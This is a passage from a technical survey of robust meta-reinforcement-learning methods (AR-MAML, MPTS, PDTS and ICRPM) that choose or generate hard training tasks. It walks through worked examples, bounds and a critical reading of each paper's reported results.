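In this example, the penalty has no effect on the first update because the generator has not yet moved. At $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss pushes $k$ up with a gradient of 0.11 and the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of 0.05. The two balance at about $k = 2.9$. The table shows where the generator would settle for other values of $\lambda$ if the meta-learner's losses stayed the same. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 for the uniform distribution here and falls as the tasks become more concentrated.

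| $\lambda$ | $k$ | Tasks from the easier half | Tasks from the hardest tenth | Divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 42% | 12% | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 13% | 26% | 0.84 | −0.41 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 0.1% | 64% | 6.3 | −1.36 |
| 0 | No limit | 0% | 100% | No limit | No limit |

At $\lambda = 1$, the constraint is so tight that training hardly differs from ordinary MAML, so the generator is not worth training. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an easy task comes up about once in 760 draws. The meta-learner may forget such tasks, and the generator would be slow to correct this because its gradient depends only on the losses of tasks it has drawn. RoML avoids this problem by always taking some tasks from the original distribution. Even at $\lambda = 0.1$, the easiest tenth of tasks makes up only about one draw in 800. A flow with more parameters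 could favour hard tasks without making easy ones so rare.

The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the losses. If training reduced every loss in the example to a tenth of its value, $\lambda = 0.1$ would have the same effect as $\lambda = 1$ has in the table, and $k$ would fall from 2.9 to 1.25. With a fixed $\lambda$, the generator therefore tends to drift back towards the original tasks as the meta-learner improves. Returns in the thousands, which are common for simulated robots, make the penalty negligible at $\lambda = 0.1$. DiAMetR avoids both problems by adjusting the weight of its penalty during training to hold the distance near a chosen limit, but this adds another update to tune.

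A trainer can use entropy to check whether the generator has collapsed. The flow makes entropy easy to calculate, since it equals the entropy of the original distribution plus the average logarithm of how much the flow stretches space. Low entropy can be appropriate, though. If only heavy robots are hard, the generator should concentrate on them, and a plot of its density will show which property makes tasks hard.

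### Who moves first

*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* describes this training as a Stackelberg game, in which the meta-learner (the leader) commits to a choice and the generator (the follower) then makes its best reply. Three made-up policies for finding a hidden goal illustrate why the order matters.

| Policy | Loss, northern goal | Loss, southern goal |
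|---|---|---|
| Searches the north | 0 | 1 |
| Searches the south | 1 | 0 |
| Searches both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the meta-learner commits first, the generator can put every goal on the side the meta-learner neglects. The meta-learner's best strategy is therefore to search both sides, for a loss of 0.6. If the generator commits first, its best choice is an even mix of goals. The meta-learner then searches only one side, because this lowers its average loss to 0.5, but it fails completely on the other. Having the meta-learner commit first is therefore better for worst-case performance.

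*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* reverses the roles. The leader chooses the hardest set of tasks with a fixed total probability, and the meta-learner follows. At equilibrium, no other set with the same total probability has a higher average loss, given the meta-learner's parameters. This game reweights tasks from the original distribution instead of training a generator.

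A leader's gradient must normally account for how the follower will react to each change. Here, if the generator has already reached its best reply, the ordinary gradient with respect to $\theta$ is correct without that calculation, for the same reason that AdMRL's gradient needs no term for changes in the best policy. In practice, a few noisy gradient steps will rarely bring the generator to its best reply. If the agent could choose only between the first two policies in the table, alternating full replies would cycle, because the goals would keep moving to whichever side the agent had just stopped searching.

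### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose training does reach an equilibrium $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$ of the penalised game, and let $J^*$ be the objective there. Since no other $\phi$ gives a higher value, every distribution that the generator can represent satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell_\tau(\theta^*)\big] \le J^* + \lambda\, D(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi).$$

In the one-dimensional example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the objective at the generator's best reply is 0.66. For a test distribution with density $2\tau$, the divergence is 0.31, so the bound limits the average loss to 0.69. The actual average loss is 0.67.

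Unlike TR-MAML's bound, which covers only mixtures of its training tasks, AR-MAML's bound covers tasks between and beyond them, provided that the flow can produce the test distribution. It also assumes the generator has found the global maximum. At a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by a small change, a harder distribution might exist elsewhere, and the bound could fail for it.

The bound applies to the average loss over a distribution of tasks. It doesn't limit the loss on any single task, because a distribution that always produces the same task has an infinite divergence from a continuous one. With $\lambda = 0$ the last term disappears, and a sufficiently flexible generator could concentrate more and more tightly around the worst task. The objective then approaches the worst-case objectives of AdMRL and TR-MAML, except that AdMRL measures regret.

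### The reinforcement learning tests

The paper tests AR-MAML on supervised problems and reinforcement learning, and reports better performance than earlier robust methods. The reinforcement learning results support the full method less strongly, because those runs set $\lambda$ to zero. This removes the constraint on the generator, leaving only its architecture, step size and training length to limit it. The runs therefore can't show whether the constraint helps a robot, or how much average return a tighter constraint could preserve. The paper also gives these results only as plots, so the gain on hard tasks is difficult to compare with RoML's.

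Some of the paper's comparisons use "adversarial" test tasks produced by the trained generator. Only AR-MAML was trained on tasks like these. A good score shows that the meta-learner can handle the hard tasks its own generator found, but the meta-learner may have weaknesses that the generator missed. Tests on the original task distribution are fairer, and a better measure of robustness would be each method's average score on its own worst 5% of tasks from that distribution.

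An unconstrained generator may also start producing tasks that no policy can do, because it is trained to maximise loss rather than regret. The return-minimising adversary in the PAIRED experiments had the same problem.

### Computation and rollouts

AR-MAML adds a second network, a gradient step for it in each round, and at least two settings to tune (the generator's step size and $\lambda$). When there are only a few task parameters, the flow can be small, and its computation should take little time compared with running a simulator. RoML's sampler is even simpler, with one parameter for each task property.

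The number of extra rollouts depends on whether the generator reuses the meta-learner's results. MAML already measures the loss after adaptation on every training task, so reusing those losses requires no new rollouts, but they were measured before the meta-learner's latest update. Training the generator against the updated parameters requires new rollouts for both adaptation and evaluation, which could roughly double the number of rollouts per round if the generator and meta-learner use batches of the same size.

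*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, by some of the same researchers, argues that robust methods evaluate many tasks just to find the hard ones and make almost no use of past results. The first criticism applies less to AR-MAML than to CVaR-ML, because AR-MAML's meta-learner trains on every task in its batch. The second applies in part because, although past losses have shaped the generator's parameters, the generator keeps no record of them and cannot predict the loss on an untried task.

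*Fast and Robust* gives another reason to be careful with a loose constraint. When a trainer picks the tasks with the highest predicted difficulty from a very large pool, they cluster in a small part of the task space. To counter this, the paper adds a term that rewards variety within each batch. AR-MAML's divergence penalty also discourages this clustering, but only when $\lambda$ is above zero.

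## Predicting which tasks are hard without running them (MPTS and PDTS, 2025)

Training an agent on the worst 10% of tasks, 16 at a time, normally requires testing it on about 160 tasks and discarding 144 of them. With MAML, each test takes some rollouts for adaptation and more to measure the return afterwards. If each step took 20 rollouts, the discarded tasks would use 5,760 rollouts per iteration.

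CVaR-ML has this drawback, and so does the two-stage strategy that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, which evaluates a large batch of tasks and then updates the meta-learner only on the worst of them. They found that it reduces worst-case losses and sometimes improves the average, but that the batch size is hard to choose, because a large batch requires many evaluations and a small one gives a poor estimate of where the tail begins. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* adds a convergence rate, a generalisation bound and an analysis of the estimated quantile, but the trainer still has to evaluate every candidate task.

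*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* replaces most of this evaluation with prediction. Its method, MPTS, trains a small neural network, called a risk predictive model, on past results to estimate how badly the agent would do on a task it hasn't tried. Scoring 1,024 candidates takes very little computation, and the trainer then runs the agent only on the 16 it selects.

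### One iteration of MPTS

The method needs a vector of numbers $\tau$ for each task, such as a target speed and a body mass. It also needs similar vectors to give similar losses, because otherwise results on some tasks would reveal nothing about others. Each iteration goes through these steps:

1. **Fit the predictor.** The trainer updates it on the latest batch of pairs $H_t$, each a task vector $\tau_i$ and the loss $\ell_i$ that the agent had there after adapting.
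2. **Predict.** The trainer draws a large pool of candidates from the original task distribution. For each one, the predictor gives a mean loss $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures its uncertainty.
3. **Select.** Each candidate gets the score $\gamma_0 m + \gamma_1 \sigma$, where $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ are fixed weights. The highest-scoring candidates form the training batch.
4. **Train.** The agent adapts to the selected tasks, and the base algorithm makes its usual update. The measured losses become the data for the next fit.

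In the first iteration there are no past results, so the trainer picks tasks at random.

The predictor is a variational autoencoder, like the network that DiAMetR uses to generate tasks, but it models losses instead of rewards or dynamics. Its encoder summarises the batch of results as a Gaussian distribution over a vector $z$. Its decoder takes a task vector and a sample of $z$ and predicts the loss. Fitting maximises

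$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|H_t)}\Big[\sum_i \log p_\psi(\ell_i \,|\, \tau_i, z)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|H_t)\,\big\|\,q_{\bar\phi}(z|H_{t-1})\big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the encoder and decoder. The sum is larger when the predicted losses match the measured ones. The Kullback–Leibler term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the new summary close to the previous one, $q_{\bar\phi}(z|H_{t-1})$, so that a single noisy batch doesn't overturn earlier evidence. To get $m$ and $\sigma$, the trainer draws several values of $z$ and compares the resulting predictions. The network is tiny. Its encoder has four hidden layers of 10 units each.

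The score follows the upper confidence bound rule, a standard way to balance choosing tasks that are predicted to be hard against trying tasks whose difficulty is uncertain. Suppose the predictor estimates a loss of 8 for a heavy robot, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a loss of 7 for a light robot, with a standard deviation of 2. If the mean and standard deviation each have a weight of 1, the scores are 8.1 and 9, so the trainer picks the light robot. If the light robot's loss turns out to be 5, updating the predictor with that result lowers its loss estimates for light robots.

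The uncertainty term matters because the predictor only gets data on the tasks it selects. If it confidently but wrongly predicts that a region is easy, the agent may never train there and the mistake can persist. On sine curves, giving uncertainty up to nine times the weight of the predicted loss lowered the average error. Selecting on uncertainty alone gave worse results, so the predicted losses also contribute.

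MPTS optimises CVaR only approximately. The paper calls it a biased surrogate because the predictor makes mistakes, the uncertainty term by design leads to some tasks outside the tail being selected, and each prediction is one policy update out of date. The convergence proof requires the gradient error from misranked tasks to eventually become smaller in magnitude than the correct gradient. Even then, training generally ends at a different policy from the one that exact CVaR optimisation would give.

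### How well predictions match results

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* tests the predictor by measuring the Pearson correlation between the predicted losses of each selected batch and the agent's actual losses on it. The correlation is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

On sine curves, the correlation stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 during training. It was about 0.4 on a robot arm that reaches for a target, and on a lunar lander it peaked above 0.6 before settling near 0.3. The paper also reports, but only in a plot, that the predictor distinguishes difficult tasks well in meta-reinforcement learning. Correlations tended to fall over time. The paper suggests this is because task selection narrows as the agent converges, so the predictor gets less varied data.

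A correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation in losses, but selection can work with rough predictions. Suppose difficulty follows a bell curve and its correlation with the predictions is 0.5 over the whole pool. The tenth of tasks predicted to be hardest would then be 0.88 standard deviations harder than average, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. Evaluating twice as many tasks as needed and keeping the harder half would give 0.80, even with exact measurements. A mediocre predictor with a large pool can therefore find slightly harder tasks than exact evaluation with a small one, without extra rollouts.

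These correlations cover only the tasks that the trainer selected. Those tasks vary less in predicted difficulty than the whole pool, which usually lowers the correlation, so the predictor may be more accurate over the whole pool. But the correlations leave out any hard task that the predictor rated easy, because the agent never ran it. A better test would occasionally run the agent on random tasks and count how many of the true worst 10% the predictor had identified.

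### Larger pools and near-duplicate tasks

Too large a pool can make MPTS perform worse, even though predicting each task's difficulty takes little compute. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* found that the average error on sine curves fell as the pool grew, but rose when the pool reached eight times the batch size. *Fast and Robust* reports that MPTS collapsed in the same way on Walker2d-Vel, where a two-legged robot has to run at a target speed. The batch held 20 tasks and the pool held 160. A plot of the selected speeds shows them bunched in a narrow range.

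Suppose target speeds run from 0 to 3 and the predicted loss rises steadily with speed. Choosing the 20 tasks with the highest predicted loss from a pool of 30 still covers most of the range, but choosing 20 from a pool of 1,280 keeps only the top 1.6%, so nearly all of them will have target speeds above 2.95. The agent then trains on 20 nearly identical tasks and may forget how to run slowly.

*Fast and Robust* proves that this clustering occurs as the candidate pool grows, if predicted difficulty has a single peak and changes continuously from task to task. The probability that the whole batch comes from any given neighbourhood of the peak, however small, approaches one. The published proof swaps the probabilities of a candidate landing inside and outside the neighbourhood, but the conclusion holds after correction because extra candidates can only increase the number of tasks near the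 peak.

In meta-reinforcement learning, MPTS avoided the problem partly by mixing randomly drawn tasks with predicted ones. *Fast and Robust* reports that getting this mix right was decisive, and that generalisation and robustness both suffered without it. RoML also draws a share of its tasks from the original distribution. Performance still fell as the pool grew, so the mixture didn't solve the problem completely. It also adds a setting to choose and uses part of each batch on tasks that may be easy.

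### Choosing a batch as a bandit problem

*Fast and Robust* introduces PDTS (posterior and diversity synergised task sampling), which keeps the MPTS predictor but changes how the trainer selects tasks. The paper treats meta-training as a decision problem in which the state is the current policy's parameters, an action is a choice of training batch, and the reward is the resulting fall in the average loss over the worst fraction of tasks.

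If the trainer looks only one step ahead, this becomes a bandit problem in which each possible batch is an arm. DiAMetR had nine arms and could try each one many times. Here, a pool of 1,280 tasks contains about $5 \times 10^{43}$ different batches of 20, and the trainer draws a new pool in every iteration, so it almost never sees the same arm twice. The paper calls this a bandit with infinitely many arms. The trainer has to estimate each arm's value from the predicted losses of its tasks. MPTS corresponds to solving this problem with an upper confidence bound.

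This framing treats the batch with the highest losses as the best arm. The proof compares one gradient step on different batches and assumes their gradients have the same length. That assumption may be false for the hardest tasks in reinforcement learning. If a robot falls immediately whatever it tries, its returns hardly vary and the gradient may be close to zero. Training on a moderately hard batch could then reduce the tail loss more, as the RMRL-GTS results also suggest.

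### The diversity term

PDTS adds a reward for variety to the selection rule. If $\hat\ell_i$ is the predicted loss of task $i$, it looks for the batch $T$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i \in T} \hat\ell_i + \gamma\, S(T).$$

Here $S(T)$ measures how far apart the tasks in the batch are, for example by the sum of squared distances between their vectors, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term.

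In a made-up example of its effect, the trainer needs three of six candidate robots, which differ in body mass. Both heavy and light bodies are hard.

| Body mass (1 is normal) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 8.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

Three nearly identical heavy robots have the three highest losses. The next table compares that batch with two others, using $\gamma = 1$ and counting each pair once.

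| Batch | Total predicted loss | Sum of squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98, 1.95, 1.92 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| 1.98, 1.95, 0.55 | 25.9 | 4.0 | 29.9 |
| 1.98, 1.60, 0.55 | 24.0 | 3.3 | 27.3 |

The batch with masses of 1.98, 1.95 and 0.55 scores highest. It includes the light robot for a small loss in total difficulty. But it still contains two near-duplicates, and raising $\gamma$ would not replace either with the robot of mass 1.60. Squared distances favour tasks far from the centre of the batch, so two tight groups at opposite ends can score higher than an even spread. A measure based on the closest pair of tasks would penalise such duplicates.

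Finding the best batch in a large pool is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so PDTS uses a simple approximation.

Performance depends heavily on the weight $\gamma$. On sine curves, performance fell sharply when $\gamma$ was zero, values between 1 and 2 worked well, and much larger values did harm. The paper recommends values near 1, or somewhat higher when tasks have very few parameters. As with the penalty in AR-MAML, the right value depends on the scale of the losses.

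### Posterior sampling

PDTS also replaces the upper confidence bound with posterior sampling. At each iteration, it draws a single new $z$ from the encoder's distribution, uses it to predict one loss for every candidate, and treats these predictions as true. DiAMetR uses a related method, Thompson sampling, to choose among its policies.

When the predicted loss is 8 ± 0.1 for the heavy robot and 7 ± 2 for the light one, the upper confidence bound picks the light robot every time until the predictions change. Posterior sampling picks it about 31% of the time if the two errors are independent and normally distributed. This method therefore trains on uncertain tasks some of the time without excluding tasks that are almost certainly hard. It also removes the need to choose $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$, and it needs one decoder pass per candidate instead of several.

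In tests on sine curves, adding the diversity term to MPTS improved its performance, and so did separately replacing its upper confidence bound with posterior sampling. With both changes, performance kept improving as the pool grew, while the original MPTS's performance collapsed.

PDTS normally uses a pool 64 times the batch size. *Fast and Robust* describes the result as nearly worst-case optimisation because the selected share of the pool approaches zero as the pool grows. This argument doesn't limit how far the diversity term can move the selection away from the worst tasks, and it doesn't account for prediction errors. With 1,280 candidates, the highest predictions will often belong to tasks whose losses the network overestimates. The selection rule therefore aims for nearly worst-case optimisation but doesn't guarantee it for the policy.

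### Results in meta-reinforcement learning

Both papers use MAML as the main base algorithm and share four sets of tasks. These are Walker2d-Vel; Walker2d-MassVel, which also varies the robot's mass; HalfCheetah-MassVel, which varies the cheetah's speed and mass; and Reacher-Pos, where a jointed arm has to reach a given point. The comparison methods include uniform sampling, group distributionally robust optimisation, and the evaluate-then-select approach of Wang and colleagues.

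*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* reports averages over 10 runs. MPTS had the highest return on the worst 10% of validation tasks in most environments. In final testing, its score on the worst 10% was more than 20% better than that of uniform sampling in every environment, though EMTL, a method that reweights tasks, did better still on Reacher-Pos. MPTS roughly matched the average return of uniform sampling on HalfCheetah-MassVel and Walker2d-Vel. On HalfCheetah-Vel, uniform sampling and group distributionally robust optimisation had slightly higher averages than MPTS. Evaluate-then-select lost average return in all three environments, although it was mostly second best on the worst 10%.

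In the PDTS experiments, which used seven seeds, every method trained on 20 tasks per iteration. They differed in how many candidates they considered:

| Method | Candidates | Extra tasks run |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 20 | 0 |
| Evaluate-then-select | 40 | 20 |
| MPTS | 30 | 0 |
| PDTS | 1,280 | 0 |

PDTS had the best return on the worst 10% of validation tasks throughout. In the final tests, it beat the other methods on the worst 10% by more than 15% everywhere except on HalfCheetah-MassVel. It also did best on the worst 30% and 50%, by smaller margins. Its average return was about the same as uniform sampling's, except on Reacher-Pos, where it was higher.

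Most of these results appear only as plots, and percentages can be misleading when returns are negative or close to zero. But *Fast and Robust* gives the actual returns for Walker2d-Vel, along with those for three versions of PDTS that use different predictors. The numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Method | Worst 10% | Worst 30% | Worst 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | −69.8 ± 7.6 | −31.7 ± 7.8 | −3.8 ± 6.7 | 38.9 ± 4.7 |
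| PDTS | −22.4 ± 3.1 | 2.9 ± 3.0 | 16.6 ± 2.9 | 40.4 ± 3.1 |
| PDTS, deeper predictor | −30.5 ± 7.1 | 0.6 ± 5.7 | 18.0 ± 4.8 | 44.4 ± 3.7 |
| PDTS, shallower predictor | −41.2 ± 4.7 | −11.3 ± 4.5 | 3.9 ± 4.3 | 33.6 ± 4.0 |
| PDTS, plain network without encoder | −41.1 ± 4.9 | −12.0 ± 5.1 | 3.4 ± 4.9 | 33.0 ± 4.6 |

PDTS gained 47 points on the worst 10% of tasks and 20 on the worst half, while the mean hardly changed. The average return on the easier half must therefore have fallen, and the figures in the table imply a drop from 81.5 with uniform sampling to 64.2 with PDTS. A designer who cares mostly about difficult tasks would accept this loss.

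The weaker predictors still beat uniform sampling in the tail, but by about 28 points instead of 47. Their mean returns were also lower, although the standard errors are large, so this difference could be noise. Better prediction appears to improve both the tail and the mean, while a deeper network raised the mean but lowered the return on the worst 10%.

The baselines do not show whether MPTS and PDTS find hard tasks as well as a thorough search by exact evaluation would. Evaluate-then-select discarded only the easiest half of its candidates, so it trained for the worst 50% of tasks, while the headline result concerns the worst 10%. To train for the worst 10%, it would have had to evaluate 200 tasks per iteration instead of 40. The comparison is still realistic for a trainer with a limited budget. The scores for the worst 10% come from only 4 of the 40 validation tasks and 10 of the 100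 test tasks.

For its PEARL tests in two of RoML's environments, *Fast and Robust* reports these returns on the worst 5% of tasks:

| Environment | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Body | 847 ± 42 | 855 ± 35 | 945 ± 26 | 993 ± 26 |
| HalfCheetah-Mass | 1,118 ± 51 | 1,197 ± 59 | 1,209 ± 45 | 1,296 ± 41 |

On HalfCheetah-Mass, MPTS leads RoML by only 12 points, far less than the standard errors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* that MPTS does substantially better than RoML on this measure. PDTS has a clearer lead over RoML, particularly on HalfCheetah-Body. In an earlier paper, RoML with VariBAD as its base scored almost as high as PDTS does here, though scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

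One research group produced most of this evidence. All five PDTS researchers had also worked on MPTS, and two of them co-wrote the evaluate-then-select papers of 2023 and 2024, so they know the baselines well and probably ran them competently. But the papers share code, environments and many settings, so their agreement is weaker support than a test by an outside group would be.

### Results in domain randomisation

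Domain randomisation trains a single policy on simulators with varied physics and gives it no adaptation phase. A predictor is useful here for the same reason, but the results don't show whether training on harder tasks helps an agent that must first identify its task.

MPTS needed a differently sized pool for each problem, while PDTS used the same ratio throughout. The batch size was 10.

| Environment | What varies | MPTS pool | PDTS pool |
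|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Strength of the main engine | 25 | 640 |
| Pusher | Friction and damping of a puck | 50 | 640 |
| ErgoReacher | Damping and torque of four joints (8 numbers) | 250 | 640 |

The MPTS pool grows with the number of task parameters. With one parameter, the top few per cent of tasks are likely to be near-duplicates, but with eight, many different combinations can be about equally hard. PDTS had a larger advantage on LunarLander and Pusher than on ErgoReacher, which fits this explanation.

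In the MPTS experiments on ErgoReacher, MPTS and evaluate-then-select improved both average and tail returns. On LunarLander, MPTS beat uniform sampling by more than 20% on the worst 10% of tasks and matched its high average. Evaluate-then-select and group distributionally robust optimisation did badly on both measures. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* suggests that these two methods trained too much on landers that no policy could save, whereas the uncertainty term kept MPTS from concentrating on a few such cases.

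That term can only reduce the problem, because MPTS predicts loss, not regret. The paper notes that a predictor can also be used with other selection rules, such as favouring tasks of medium difficulty. A variant called MoPPS uses such a rule when fine-tuning reasoning models. If the predictions were accurate enough, applying this rule to robots would resemble using the learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues, but without the millions of steps needed to measure success rates.

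PDTS beat uniform sampling by more than 8% on the worst 10% of tasks in all three environments, and by 73% on LunarLander. It also matched uniform sampling's best average return with 2.4 times fewer training steps on Pusher and 1.3 times fewer on LunarLander. Training on hard tasks can therefore speed up gains in average return too, perhaps because the agent spends less time on tasks it has already mastered.

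Both papers also tested landers with engine strengths of 1 to 4 and 20 to 23, outside the training range of 4 to 20. All the methods in the MPTS experiments struggled with the weakest engines, but MPTS did best there. In the PDTS experiments, PDTS lost the least performance. Both methods had favoured low engine strengths during training, so their agents had practised near the lower end of the range. That practice helps when the new tasks lie just beyond the known hard ones, but there is little reason to expect it to help with a change that the task vector doesn't describe, such as wind.

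*Fast and Robust* added two tests in which the robot sees through a camera. In one, a robot arm must stand a peg upright under varying light, and in the other, a four-legged robot walks to different goals. In both tests, PDTS had the best success rate on the worst half of tasks, and its average tended to rise faster during training. The correlation between predicted and measured returns was above 0.5 for both PDTS and MPTS, with PDTS somewhat higher. Evaluate-then-select did poorly, and uniform sampling had the lowest final success rate on the walking task.

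### Running time and memory

On Walker2d-Vel, evaluate-then-select took 1.35 times as long as uniform sampling because of its extra rollouts, which MPTS avoids. On sine curves with MAML, evaluate-then-select took about 1.5 times as long as uniform sampling, and MPTS took 1.14 times as long. The model being trained there is so small that even a tiny predictor adds noticeable time.

The difference is greater for large models. In a test of few-example image classification with CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, MPTS used 1% more time and memory than uniform sampling, while evaluate-then-select used 33% more time and 61% more memory. Across six datasets, MPTS also raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points on the worst 10% of problems and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on average. The trade-off seen with robots did not appear in these tests.

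PDTS has similar time and memory requirements. In the camera-based tests, where rendering makes every rollout computationally demanding, PDTS used about as much of both as uniform sampling, and only evaluate-then-select needed clearly more.

All of these measurements compare prediction with a method that evaluates two tasks for each one it keeps. Selecting the worst 10% by direct evaluation would require evaluating ten tasks for each one kept. If each additional batch of evaluations on Walker2d-Vel added the same 35%, training would take about four times as long as with uniform sampling.

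## Correcting out-of-date difficulty predictions (ICRPM, 2026)

The MPTS predictor learns from losses measured on one policy, but the trainer uses it to choose tasks for the next one. In between, the agent trains on a batch of hard tasks, so the tasks that were hardest before may not be hardest now. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this predictor with ICRPM (in-context risk predictive model), which estimates losses under the updated policy without extra rollouts.

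### How two tasks change places

Let $\ell_t(\tau)$ be the loss on task $\tau$ of the policy at iteration $t$. The difficulty ranking of two tasks flips if

$$\mathrm{sgn}\big[\ell_t(\tau_i) - \ell_t(\tau_j)\big] \neq \mathrm{sgn}\big[\ell_{t+1}(\tau_i) - \ell_{t+1}(\tau_j)\big].$$

Suppose the trainer has one place left in a batch and must choose between a heavy robot and a light one. The previous batch contained mostly heavy robots, so the last update helped them more. The losses here are made up, and the last row assumes that they change in proportion to the size of the update.

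| | Heavy robot | Light robot | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the update | 8.0 | 7.6 | Heavy |
| Loss after the update | 7.0 | 7.5 | Light |
| Loss after an update a quarter as large | 7.75 | 7.58 | Heavy |

A predictor that matched the old losses exactly would still pick the heavy robot, which is now the easier task. The order flips because the gap between the two losses was only 0.4 and the update shifts it by 0.9. The effect on selection depends on how unevenly the tasks improve. If the update had lowered both losses by 1.0, every prediction would be wrong by 1.0, but the ranking would still be right.

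*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* acknowledges this lag and proves that the ranking of a set of tasks will probably stay the same after an update if the learning rate is small enough compared with the smallest gap between any two losses. This condition is hard to meet, because if the losses of 30 candidates were spread at random between 0 and 1, the smallest gap would average about 0.001. But swapping two tasks with nearly equal losses does little harm, since either is a reasonable choice.

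The MPTS paper also argues that the lag fades during training, because its convergence proof uses a learning rate that falls towards zero. Wen and colleagues reply that real training often violates the conditions for a stable ranking. The published settings for the MPTS meta-reinforcement learning tests with MAML list a learning rate of 0.1 and mention no decay.

### The two parts of the error

Wen and colleagues bound the average gap between the old predictor's estimate $\hat\ell_t$ and the loss under the next policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

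$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big|\hat\ell_t(\tau) - \ell_{t+1}(\tau)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{app}} + \epsilon_{\text{gen}}(B,\delta)} \;+\; L\eta G.$$

The square root covers errors in estimating the old losses. Its first term, $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, is the squared error of the best predictor that the network could represent. The second reflects scarce data, since the predictor learns from a batch of only $B$ tasks:

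$$\epsilon_{\text{gen}} = 4R_B + 2M^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2B}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $R_B$ is a Rademacher complexity, as in TR-MAML's bound.

The last term, $L\eta G$, comes from the lag. Gradients have a length of at most $G$, so an update with learning rate $\eta$ moves the policy's parameters by at most $\eta G$, and a task's loss changes by at most $L$ times that distance. With $L = G = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the lag contributes up to 0.4, however many tasks the predictor learns from, and halving the learning rate halves this limit.

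The bound is too loose to indicate how accurate a real predictor is. For losses between 0 and 1, a batch of 20 tasks and 95% confidence, the part due to scarce data alone is at least 0.78, whereas a predictor that always gives 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. The proof also assumes that the batch is a random sample from the task distribution, although MPTS deliberately picks hard tasks. The bound only limits how much error the lag could cause, so the lag may cause less in practice.

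### Predicting the next result from the last batch

ICRPM uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One iteration goes as follows:

1. **Read the latest results.** Each pair in the latest batch $H_t$, a task vector and its measured loss, becomes one input to the network. The order of the pairs doesn't matter.
2. **Predict.** The network compares each candidate task with the encoded pairs and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for its loss under the updated policy.
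3. **Select and run.** The trainer picks the candidates with the highest predicted means and runs the agent on them, which produces the next batch of results, $H_{t+1}$.
4. **Learn from the outcome.** The trainer now has the losses that the network should have predicted from $H_t$, so these two batches become a new training example.

"In-context" means that the network takes the latest results as input when it predicts, without changing its weights. Its weights change only in the fourth step, which minimises

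$$-\sum_{k=1}^{W}\gamma^k\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ln p_\phi\big(\ell_{t-k+1}(\tau_i)\,\big|\,\tau_i, H_{t-k}\big).$$

Here $t$ is the latest completed batch, $\tau_i$ runs over the tasks in batch $t-k+1$, and $\phi$ denotes the network's parameters. The window $W$ is 3 and the decay $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the three most recent transitions between batches get weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. With 20 tasks per batch, each update uses 60 measured losses instead of 20. A longer window would supply more data, but from policies that differ more from the current one.

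The network reads only one batch at a time, and all the losses in a batch come from the same policy, so the input shows no trend over time. It has to learn from earlier transitions how losses usually change. For example, it might learn that they fall fastest on tasks similar to those the agent has just practised.

### When looking ahead reduces the error

If $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ is the change in the policy's parameters, a first-order estimate of the next loss is

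$$m_t(\tau) = \ell_t(\tau) + \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t,\tau)^\top \Delta_t.$$

The second term is the local drift in difficulty. In the robot example, if the slopes implied a fall of 1.1 for the heavy robot and 0.1 for the light one, the estimates would be 6.9 and 7.5, which are in the right order.

Wen and colleagues prove that if ICRPM's predictions are within $\epsilon_{\text{IC}}$ of $m_t$ on average, then

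$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big|\hat\ell^{\,\text{IC}}_{t+1}(\tau) - \ell_{t+1}(\tau)\big| \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{IC}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\eta^2G^2,$$

where $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. With $\beta = 1$ and the earlier values of $\eta$ and $G$, the last term is 0.02, compared with 0.4 for the lag. Halving the learning rate now divides it by four.

The result depends on $\epsilon_{\text{IC}}$ being small, meaning that the predictor has captured the local drift. The proposition assumes this and does not bound $\epsilon_{\text{IC}}$. ICRPM receives neither the policy's parameters nor its gradients, so it must infer the drift from tasks and losses. Wen and colleagues accept that the method may be less reliable after abrupt policy updates, with very noisy rewards, or in regions that recent batches hardly covered.

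### Results on robots

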